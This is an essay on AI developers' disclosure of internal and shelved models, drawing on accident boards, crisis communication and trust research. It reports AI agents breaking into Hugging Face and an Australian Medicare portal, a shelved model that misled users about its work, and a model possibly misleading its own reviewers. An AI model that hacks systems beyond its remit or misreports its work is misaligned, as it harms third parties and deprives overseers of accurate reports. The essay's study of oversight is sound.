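*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts that developers should disclose about models they use themselves. The list covers models whose work shapes a company's own AI development, such as research, producing training data and evaluating other models, even if customers can also use them. California's law and the EU code already call for some information about internal use, but neither specifies what it should include.

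The first of Charnock and colleagues' four categories is capabilities. A developer would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research skill, what share of its computing power they use, and where they far outperform anything it has released. Outsiders could then estimate how risky the models are and how fast the company is progressing. But rivals could also learn about a new training run long before release, or speed up their own research when they saw a competitor shift computing power to internal work. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators how the models are related, then publishing this after a short delay. Developers could publish summarised computing figures, or share them only in confidence if publishing them might set off a race.

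The second category, usage, covers what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This information shows where an accident could do the most damage, for example when a model writes training data for its successor. But publishing it may reveal a company's working methods or attract criticism. The researchers therefore propose publishing broad types of task and giving the details to trusted third parties. They concede that a regulator may still dislike what it finds, but they think developers benefit from finding such problems early.

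The third category, safety mitigations, includes monitoring systems, attempts to defeat them, and models' scores on tests for misaligned behaviour. Outside experts who know about a safeguard can look for holes in it, but so can attackers or a model trying to evade monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which is fairly safe to describe publicly, from the safeguards that catch violations. Developers would send details of the safeguards to third parties through encrypted channels.

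The last category, governance, covers who may use the models, which uses the company forbids, and how it handles incidents. Outsiders can check whether the company has considered particular dangers, such as a model altering its own weights. A company that has to publish its faults might stop looking for them, or it might use a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. Confidential reviews might reduce the first risk by making developers less afraid of scrutiny, but they wouldn't do much about the second.

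These arguments are about likely effects, and the researchers didn't measure the benefits or the burden on developers. Their division between public and private information also has a gap, because it lets each developer decide what to publish and what to share in confidence until the risks of disclosure are clearer, even though developers may gain from silence. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them, but this would require someone to obtain contrary evidence.

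### What a shelved model would require

Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to a section in each system card. They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. Regular reports could cover shelved models, which usually don't get a system card. One of the four disclosures they would prioritise is how a company's internal models differ in capability from its public ones. A model shelved for being too capable may account for much of that difference.

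The framework is about models in use, so it would stop covering a shelved model when staff stopped using it, but the same approach still works. In the earlier example, a company shelves a model after three months of internal use because the model misleads users about its work. The table shows one way to divide the information if the model can also break into well-defended computer systems and the company keeps the weights. The 90-day report comes from the framework, and the other timings are illustrative.

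| Fact | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The model existed, and the broad reason for shelving it | Everyone | Within days of the decision |
| Whether the company kept the weights and whether staff still use the model | Everyone | In the same notice, with an update if this changes |
| Test scores and conditions | Overseeing body, then the public | Next 90-day report; published after a fixed period, or sooner if a released model matches the scores |
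| What staff used the model for, including any training data it wrote | Overseeing body in full, the public in outline | Next 90-day report |
| The attacks it devised | Owners of the vulnerable software, and the overseeing body | At once; published only after repair, if ever |
| How the company protects the weights | Overseeing body | Next 90-day report; not published |

The first two facts can go straight to the public, since requiring an official's approval would delay them for no benefit. The software owners can't wait either. The overseer's judgement is most useful for the test scores, which could help the public assess the developer's decision but might also encourage rivals or criminals. The training data deserves attention because a shelved model's faults could spread to a successor that learned from it.

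### Accident boards

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, has long had to publish its findings while protecting sensitive evidence. It is independent of the Department of Transportation and the aviation regulator. According to NTSB (2024) guidance, the president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The members vote on the probable cause of each accident.

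The Board relies on the companies involved for technical knowledge, so manufacturers and airlines can join an investigation as parties. A company's representative signs an NTSB form acknowledging that parties may not withhold any relevant information from the Board. A company that prejudices the investigation can lose its party status, which is a real penalty because the investigation would then continue without it.

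Congress has decided in advance how and when the Board discloses some of its most sensitive evidence, the cockpit voice recording. The Board may not release the recording itself, which keeps the pilots' voices private, but under the US Code (2019) it must publish any part of the transcript that it considers relevant. It does this at a public hearing or, if there isn't one, when it places most of the other factual reports in its public file, called the docket.

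Even this arrangement has leaked information. In 2026 people used new computing methods to reconstruct approximate cockpit audio from sound charts that the Board had published, including charts from a UPS cargo crash in Louisville. The Board responded by taking its whole docket system offline, according to NTSB's *Docket Status*, so the public temporarily lost access to files on unrelated accidents too. An overseer that publishes extracts from an AI model's tests could face the same problem, because better tools might later recover more from those extracts than anyone can today.

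The party system also creates a conflict of interest. As the law firm Kreindler points out in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, companies that help to investigate a crash are often potential defendants in the lawsuits that follow. The firm sues over crashes for a living, but its point is fair, and an AI board that borrowed engineers from developers would have the same problem. Under the court's ruling, people who think the Board got the cause wrong also can't ask a court to correct it.

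An accident board is a less complete model for AI oversight because it can usually learn of a plane crash without being notified. Shelving an AI system leaves no visible evidence, so the law would have to require developers to notify an AI board as well as give the board power to investigate.

### The Hugging Face review

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had only used internally. OpenAI later discontinued the model by deactivating and encrypting it. It also let outsiders investigate what the model had done.

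Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

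OpenAI's cooperation improved the investigation. Only one visit was planned, but after the reviewers complained that their data was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them a much fuller set, which led them to revise their report substantially.

The review was still narrower than METR had wanted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had called for reviewers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. The reviewers got the interviews and most of the records, but they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. The agreed scope also excluded the behaviour's origins in training, OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, and related events before and after the chosen dates.

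Switching off a dangerous model can therefore make it harder to investigate. OpenAI had good reason to restrict this one, and keeping the weights at least means it could be tested under supervision later. Deleting a model after an incident rules out such a test.

Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

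The public got a long report with some important limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted there. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers hadn't seen those findings beforehand and didn't check them.

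The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that this had affected their judgement in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI's terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". METR isn't strictly an overseeing body, because it was there at OpenAI's invitation and has no authority over the company.

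Anthropic offered METR better terms in October 2026. Six METR employees received equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other reviewers have less freedom, and those in its lowest tier need approval to publish.

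The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers had read a private version of the report, which the public could see only with redactions. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read just the redacted report would have had only Anthropic's opinion.

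However, a second report published that day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. Readers couldn't examine that evidence, but METR could still give its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

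That report also revealed models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from 2026 and one from 2022, all under codenames. The disclosure doesn't establish that Anthropic had shelved any of them, but it shows that a reviewer can tell the public about unreleased models without explaining how to build them.

### What the overseeing body owes the public

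Like a developer, an overseer can fail the public by acting slowly, accepting a convenient account, or keeping quiet about its own mistakes. In the Australian Medicare breach, for example, delays by a company and a government added up.

An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the message to an email address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the next afternoon.

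Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The portal had stayed online with the flaw for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and all but five of those days passed before the company sent its email. The agent probably did little damage, but any other intruder could have used the same flaw in the meantime.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. A short warning in August, with a full account later, would have let the agency close the portal weeks earlier.

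The government also took time. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. The prime minister announced it to the public on 24 September and set up a review that day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Officials at Services Australia worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. They had a decent reason to wait, because staff were still checking the logs. But the portal had been offline for three days, so publicity was less likely to lead attackers to it. The agency had also run the vulnerable portal and missed the first email, which gave it its own reasons to delay publicity. The messages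 don't show which motive mattered more.

A body in that position owes people an account of its own conduct, including when it first knew, what it did next, and whether it relied on the developer's word. METR (2026) set a useful example with a smaller problem when it described how attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but treated both events as near misses. An overseer that holds many developers' secrets is an attractive target, so developers and the public need to know how well it protects those secrets.

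### Safeguards against a failing overseer

A written reason for each redaction makes it harder to withhold embarrassing information by calling it dangerous. METR's table of withheld evidence helps, because readers can see which conclusions rest on material they can't examine. But METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was withheld. In those cases, someone else with access to the material has to decide whether the reason is good enough.

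An appeal offers a remedy when an overseer withholds too much, whether it is honest but too cautious or is protecting somebody. People who are refused records by the NTSB can appeal, as the agency's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* sets out. METR's right to question Anthropic's redactions in public is weaker, because Anthropic doesn't have to reverse them. A judge or independent panel that could read the withheld passages and order their release would be a stronger check.

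Fixed publication dates address delay, which can happen without any bad motive. Everyone involved in the Medicare case could give a reason for waiting a little longer. By September OpenAI was working to deadlines for other incidents. According to news coverage quoted in an Australian official's email, these were six business days for an incident that was ready to disclose and 12 for one that needed a minor investigation. A similar deadline for shelved models would need exceptions, such as for a flaw that nobody has repaired. But the overseer should have to justify each extension and set a new date, so that information doesn't stay secret simply because everyone has forgotten about it.

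Reports to a legislature are the best protection against an overseer that hides its own failure. The Medicare timeline became public because a senator asked for the documents and the minister tabled them in November. The annual reports that American state laws require will combine and anonymise information about incidents, so they may not show a legislator that an office did nothing about a warning for a month. Committees also need the power to see the underlying papers, in private if necessary.

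None of these measures helps if a developer can withdraw its cooperation. The commenter on LessWrong suggested a law that would make companies submit to outside investigation once an incident passed a set level of severity. Reviewers would then not have to worry about being invited back, but the law wouldn't cover a model shelved before it caused an incident. For those models, the overseer would need a right to inspect internal test results before any harm occurs. Private interviews with staff, which METR has proposed, would also help the overseer find models that managers hadn't mentioned.

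Reuters reports that experts question the independence of reviewers selected by Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator could instead appoint the reviewers and pay them from a levy on all large developers, so that no single company could replace a reviewer with a friendlier one.

Even a well-chosen overseer needs enough staff. Jacob Krell of the AI security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compares them with the larger teams of examiners inside big banks. Six people can still find serious faults in the areas they examine. But a small team will probably spend its time on the models a company is using now, and could easily leave a model shelved last year unexamined. The overseer should therefore publish what it didn't have time to check, so that nobody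 mistakes its silence about a model for approval.

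## Whether disclosure causes fear or instability

One reason for withholding information about a discontinued AI system is that disclosure might cause alarm. "Alarm" can mean panic, worry, loss of trust in AI developers, or falling markets, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. A frightening headline about a shelved model, for example, shows how an editor chose to present the story, but not that readers acted on it.

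### Panic

Sociologists use the word "panic" more narrowly than journalists do. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), Enrico Quarantelli defined it as acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without considering others or looking for alternatives. A frightened family that packs a car and drives to a relative's house isn't panicking by this definition.

Quarantelli thought that people panic only when they believe they are about to lose their only way out, feel powerless to stop the threat, and feel that nobody will help them. A crowd at the one unlocked door of a burning nightclub might meet all three conditions, but people in most disasters don't. Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, likewise concludes from years of disaster research that panic is "quite rare at least in the United States". The popular belief that crowds panic easily comes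 partly from films in which people climb over friends and strangers to save themselves, and Clarke notes that officials spread it too.

Unlike people in a burning nightclub, people who hear that a company has shelved an AI model aren't trapped and don't have to act within minutes. Disaster researchers mostly study events such as floods and fires, so their findings don't predict exactly how people would react to such news. But if people rarely panic when their homes flood, they are unlikely to panic over a model that its developer has already switched off.

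*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) proposes that officials and other powerful people can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, citing examples such as the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The paper calls its argument "evocative, not definitive", and it doesn't show how often any of this happens. It does suggest asking a developer that cites public panic as a reason for silence whether it has evidence about the public or is just describing its own anxiety.

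### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania looks like a counterexample. On 28 March 1979, one of its reactors lost cooling water and part of the core melted. Two days later, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The sociologist Kai Erikson put their number at about 3,500. A telephone survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had left. Some were the young children's parents and siblings, but they can't account for most of the difference.

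Writers disagree about whether the Three Mile Island evacuation was a panic. Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Panic at Three Mile Island* describes over 100,000 "panic-stricken" residents fleeing the area. Time magazine reported then that there was no panic, although thousands had left. Under Quarantelli's definition, Time's description is more accurate, because most evacuees stayed with friends or relatives, and most could go home by 4 April.

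Officials gave people reason to be confused. On Thursday, the day after the accident, Thornburgh said there was "no cause for alarm", including for pregnant women and little children, according to a news report posted online by Dickinson College. He also complained that the public was getting "conflicting" information. On Friday morning, NRC staff tried to withdraw an evacuation notice, as Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, assured Thornburgh that nobody needed to evacuate, but suggested that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh then advised everyone within ten miles to stay inside.

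Later that same Friday, he advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave. He said the advice was "in the interest of taking every precaution", according to WHYY's *40 years later, the prospect of a Three Mile Island-related evacuation*. Within about a day, a pregnant woman living near the plant had heard that she was safe, that she should stay indoors, and that she should leave.

In the NRC's survey, households could give several reasons for having left. About 91% said that the situation seemed dangerous, 83% that the information was confusing, and 76% that they wanted to avoid a forced evacuation later. The survey can't show how many would have stayed if officials had been consistent, but silence wouldn't have prevented the confusion. WHYY reports that some families began leaving on the Wednesday, long before the governor advised anyone to go.

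Conflicting information doesn't fully explain why people flee, since they also leave in large numbers when officials' advice is fairly clear. WITF's *could a three mile island related mass evacuation happen today* (2019) reports that about 6.8 million people fled Hurricane Irma in Florida in 2017, about 3 million of them from areas without an evacuation order. It also says emergency planners learned from Three Mile Island that there is little point in telling only certain groups near a plant to go, because everyone else will leave too.

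Organisations that withdraw a faulty AI system could have a similar problem. Suppose a hospital stops using a tool that misread scans of patients over 70. If it announces only that, patients aged 60 will reasonably wonder about their own scans, and many will call. The hospital could reduce unnecessary calls by explaining how it checked younger patients' results and what it found. It should agree the wording with the tool's maker and the regulator before the announcement, so that patients don't get three different accounts.

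### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

The best-known scare about a discontinued AI system began with a research project at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to bargain. Two players saw the same collection of books, hats and balls, and had to agree in ordinary English how to divide it. The items were worth different amounts to each player, and neither knew the other's values. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each player, and players who failed to agree got nothing. The researchers paid people online to play the game, collected 5,808 conversations and trained a model to imitate them.

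The model's English was fluent, but it gave in too easily. The researchers therefore had it practise against a second model and adjusted its weights to favour conversations that earned it more points. They kept the second model fixed because when they updated both, the conversations drifted away from human language. The scores didn't depend on good English, so the two models could do well with strings of words that made little sense to people. They also returned to imitation training after every four practice updates.

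The strongest version also simulated how a conversation might continue before it chose a reply. It averaged 8.3 points against the basic model's 4.2. Its advantage over people was much smaller, at 4.6 points to 4.2, and only 57% of those conversations ended in a deal. Some models feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later. The researchers reported these results in June 2017 and published their code and data. They mentioned the drift in language only briefly.

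Early coverage was calm. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) described the odd language and explained that the researchers had adjusted their model in response. But at the end of July, other outlets began reporting that Facebook had shut down its chatbots because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), which told journalists to calm down, reported that the British newspaper The Sun had asked "Are machines taking over?" and that the Australian channel Seven News had spoken of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

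There was no emergency. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) explains that the researchers had reprogrammed the chatbots, and that many reports failed to mention that this was a research project and not a feature for Facebook's users. Lewis had told the magazine Fast Company that the team ended the conversations because it wanted "bots who could talk to people". The Independent included this explanation and added that the researchers hadn't panicked.

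Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, replied on his Facebook page on 31 July. Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) reports that he called the coverage irresponsible and said there was nothing alarming in the work. Netimperative also quotes him accepting that AI agents inventing a language "may sound alarming/unexpected to people outside the field". Facebook itself hadn't issued a statement, according to Newslaundry.

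Supporters of secrecy can fairly point out that the researchers published nearly everything and still couldn't prevent a scare. But the same facts had been public for about six weeks without causing one. The alarming part of the story was the false claim that Facebook had ended the experiment out of fear. A short official explanation of why the researchers had changed the experiment would have helped journalists check that claim. It might not have stopped every bad headline, since Lewis's explanation was already available to anyone who looked.

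It is also unclear how much the headlines worried readers. Surveys are better evidence, although they usually ask about AI in general. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in June 2025. The increase came after the launch of ChatGPT. The figure barely changed over the next two years, even though OpenAI very publicly withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Surveys this far apart would miss a brief scare, but they suggest that people's worry depends more on the AI products around them than on announcements that a company has withdrawn one.

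### Headlines about GPT-6.1 Astra

The press covered the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in very different tones, though most reports drew on the same interview with OpenAI's Saachi Jain. Stanciuc (2026) used a plain headline, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* was slightly more dramatic, but it explained the faults accurately, and its writer preferred to wait for an AI that is honest about its work. Readers may well be reassured that a company stopped a faulty model before release.

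Other reports made the faults sound worse. Jain had said that the model fell short in how it "communicates back to the user" about its work, but Gangwar's summary was that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. 24 Kanal's Ukrainian report, *OpenAI скасувала оновлення для моделі Astra через проблеми з безпекою*, described the model as "systematically" distorting the facts about what it had done, while Digital Trends reported that it did so only sometimes.

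An article can also be much more careful than its headline. The headline of Origo's Hungarian report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) says that a new ChatGPT model proved too dangerous to release. The article explains that British government tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra took place in a simulation and didn't touch real systems. It also reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra kept to more of its safety restrictions than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

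The most lurid example is TheBlaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), whose headline adds that the chatbot "wouldn't stop acting like a supervillain". Almost all the figures in the article come from the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Astra developed and tested an attack in 38.8% of cases, over four times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The article identifies Astra as the shelved model's predecessor, but a quick reader could easily think the numbers describe the shelved model.

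OpenAI's announcement gave no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so journalists who wanted numbers had to take them from another model. If OpenAI had published the scores, some journalists would still have written about supervillains, but readers could have checked their claims.

These articles show how journalists wrote about the model, but not whether the public became more worried. A poll could show that if similar groups answered the same questions just before and just after 28 September 2026. Market data help little because OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded at the time, and its partners' share prices change for many other reasons.

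### Trust

The strongest evidence that disclosure can have a bad effect concerns trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, on how trust changes when people and firms disclose that they used AI. For example, participants who learned that a professor had used AI to grade work trusted the professor about 16% less than those who didn't. Trust fell in all 13 experiments, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

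Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found something similar in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2025). They showed about 1,500 Americans AI-written news articles and labelled some as AI-generated. Readers rated the labelled news about half a point lower on an 11-point trust scale, though they didn't judge the articles less accurate. This drop in trust largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources the AI had used.

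These experiments concern people who use AI, whereas a developer that shelves a faulty model is also showing that it is careful. The effect on trust could therefore be smaller, or even positive. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is closer in one way, because it tested explanations of a disappointing result. Students in an online course graded one another's work, and software adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. When Kizilcec added the raw grades and the calculation, their trust fell again. The sample was only 103 students, but the result suggests that an explanation can help more than detailed data.

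The findings on third-party exposure also help explain why a company might stay silent. Suppose that announcing a fault lowers trust in a developer by 10 points on some scale, and that a leak lowers it by 25. Silence then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of a leak is below 40%. A company that is good at keeping secrets may therefore protect its reputation by saying nothing, but its customers don't benefit from trusting it only because they don't know about the fault.

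In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that trust seemed to have fallen as institutions became more open. She argued that deception, rather than secrecy, damages trust, and that an organisation can publish a great deal and still deceive people. Publication can even encourage deception, because people who know that everyone will read their words may choose them to look good. It can also give readers more information than they can sort or check.

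O'Neill therefore thinks the aim should be to help people trust organisations that deserve it and distrust the rest, rather than to increase trust for its own sake. If a developer has been careless, a disclosure that lowers trust in it has worked as it should.

Her argument gives good reason to doubt promises that disclosure will make people trust AI companies. It does little to justify secrecy, because people can't judge well whom to trust without information. It mainly affects what a disclosure should contain. Readers have a way to check a shelving notice that gives a test score and names an outside evaluator who saw the full results, but they may not have a way to check a 200-page file unless somebody explains which pages matter.

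### Learning late from a leak

Withholding information doesn't always keep people calm, because the facts may come out anyway. In one well-documented case, a personality quiz app on Facebook collected data about the people who took the quiz and their Facebook friends, and its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Guardian reported on this in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and told the companies holding the data to delete it, but didn't tell the affected users.

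In March 2018 a former Cambridge Analytica employee, Christopher Wylie, gave a much fuller account to the Observer and the New York Times. Facebook later estimated that the app might have collected data on up to 87 million people. In surveys by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, the share of users who agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to 27% a week after the story broke. Facebook's shares fell by about 7% on the first day of trading after the story and took until May to recover.

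In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission said that for over two years Facebook had described the misuse of users' data as only a risk, though it knew the misuse had already happened. Investors who bought shares in those years paid a price that didn't reflect the problem. Part of the fall in the share price in 2018, after the misuse became widely known, was therefore a delayed correction rather than instability caused by disclosure.

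It is unclear from this case how much of the damage came from the delay. Users might have been just as angry in 2015, and by 2018 they also knew that Cambridge Analytica had worked on Donald Trump's presidential campaign. But Facebook's silence didn't protect its reputation in the end, and it left 87 million people without a warning for more than two years.

Secrecy about discontinued systems would do little to protect markets from AI news. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, after investors noticed cheap and capable models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released openly.

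### When fear is reasonable

Some disclosures ought to frighten people. In October 2001, somebody posted a letter containing anthrax to the US Senate. Officials believed that sealed envelopes wouldn't endanger postal workers, so they kept the Brentwood sorting centre in Washington open for several days after the letter arrived. Two Brentwood workers died of anthrax. They might have survived if the staff and officials had been more afraid.

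Fear is proportionate when it matches the size and likelihood of the danger, judged by what people know at the time. By that standard, many of the families who left the area around Three Mile Island acted sensibly. The accident released little radiation, but nobody could have promised them that on the Friday, and staying with relatives for a few days was a small inconvenience. The fear of Facebook's chatbots wasn't proportionate, because the chatbots could only exchange messages about books, hats and balls.

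If a withdrawn chatbot encouraged people to stop taking their medication, its users should be worried enough to check with a doctor. That worry is a benefit of disclosure, so a developer can reasonably object only to fear that the facts don't justify.

However, people can respond reasonably as individuals and still cause harm together. During Hurricane Irma, drivers sat in traffic for hours, and many of them had come from outside the evacuation areas. Bank runs work the same way. If a company announced that its shelved model could break into a bank's payment system, each customer would have a good reason to withdraw money immediately, and the withdrawals could ruin the bank even if nobody attacked it.

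The risk of a bank run justifies a short delay in disclosure, as with other unrepaired flaws, and it may justify never naming the bank. But few discontinued systems create this risk. News of a shelved model that is good at hacking gives nobody a reason to withdraw money from a particular bank. People who learn that an employer has dropped a biased hiring tool might appeal, but thousands of appeals would only inconvenience the employer.

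### An experiment on timing and source

None of this evidence directly compares prompt disclosure with the realistic alternatives, late disclosure and a leak. An experiment could do this by dividing 4,000 people into four equal groups and asking them to read about a fictional company. Three groups would read that the company shelved a model because it misled testers in 12% of trials. One of these groups would read that the company announced this within a week, another that it announced it two years later, and the third that an employee leaked it after two years. The fourth group would read about the company but not the model. The facts about the model would be the same in all three versions that mentioned it.

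Comparing the early and late announcements would show the effect of delay, and comparing the late announcement with the leak would show the effect of the source. The researchers would measure worry and trust separately, ask what people planned to do, and repeat the questions two weeks later to see whether any effect lasted. With 1,000 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference as small as about an eighth of a standard deviation. They could also tell half the readers in each disclosure group about the test conditions, to see whether this context prevents misreading.

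Research on organisational crises gives some idea of how people might react to disclosure. *Stealing Thunder* (2005), by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when somebody else did. Those who rated it as more credible also thought the crisis was less severe.

A survey of this kind could test the main claims about worry and trust. If people who heard early were no more worried than those who heard late, and trusted the company more, delay would not help keep the public calm. If the early announcement caused more worry than hearing nothing but less than the leak, the argument for silence would depend on how likely a leak was. The survey couldn't measure market effects. To do that, researchers would have to compare share prices around real announcements and leaks from listed companies, and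 there are still few of these.

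## How long secrecy about an old system stays useful

Keeping information about a discontinued AI system secret stops protecting people once rivals and attackers can learn it elsewhere. For many facts about AI models, that happens within months, though a few stay dangerous for decades.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several believable paragraphs from a short prompt. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, so it chose a staged release. It immediately published a version with about a twelfth of the full model's weights, then larger versions in May and August.

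Within days of the August version's release, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The staged release therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. OpenAI had made copying easier by publishing a paper on the model's design and how it collected the training text. It might have stayed ahead longer if it had published only test scores. It's hard to tell whether the six months did any good, since no obvious flood of machine-written fake news followed the full release either.

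### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software were given access. They could then repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Mythos Preview wasn't strictly a discontinued system, because the partners were using it, but it is a good test of how long a company can keep a dangerous capability to itself.

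*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a few of the software flaws in detail and withholds most of the rest, because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. For some of the withheld flaws, it includes a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's owner.

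A developer could use the same method for a shelved model by publishing a hash of the full test results on the day it announced the decision, and the results themselves some months later. Readers could then check that nobody had changed the results in the meantime.

The security firm Aisle claimed within days that small public models could already do much of what Anthropic had described. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, explains that the firm isolated the faulty code from two of Anthropic's published examples and showed it to eight models. All eight recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). The other example, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, was much harder. One small model explained it fully, but another judged the code secure.

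Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that Aisle had told the models where to look and hinted at what to look for. The models also had no tools, and Aisle didn't test whether any of their proposed attacks worked. Fort acknowledges these limits. When Aisle later showed six models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each, only one got it right every time. Three wrongly reported a flaw in all three runs.

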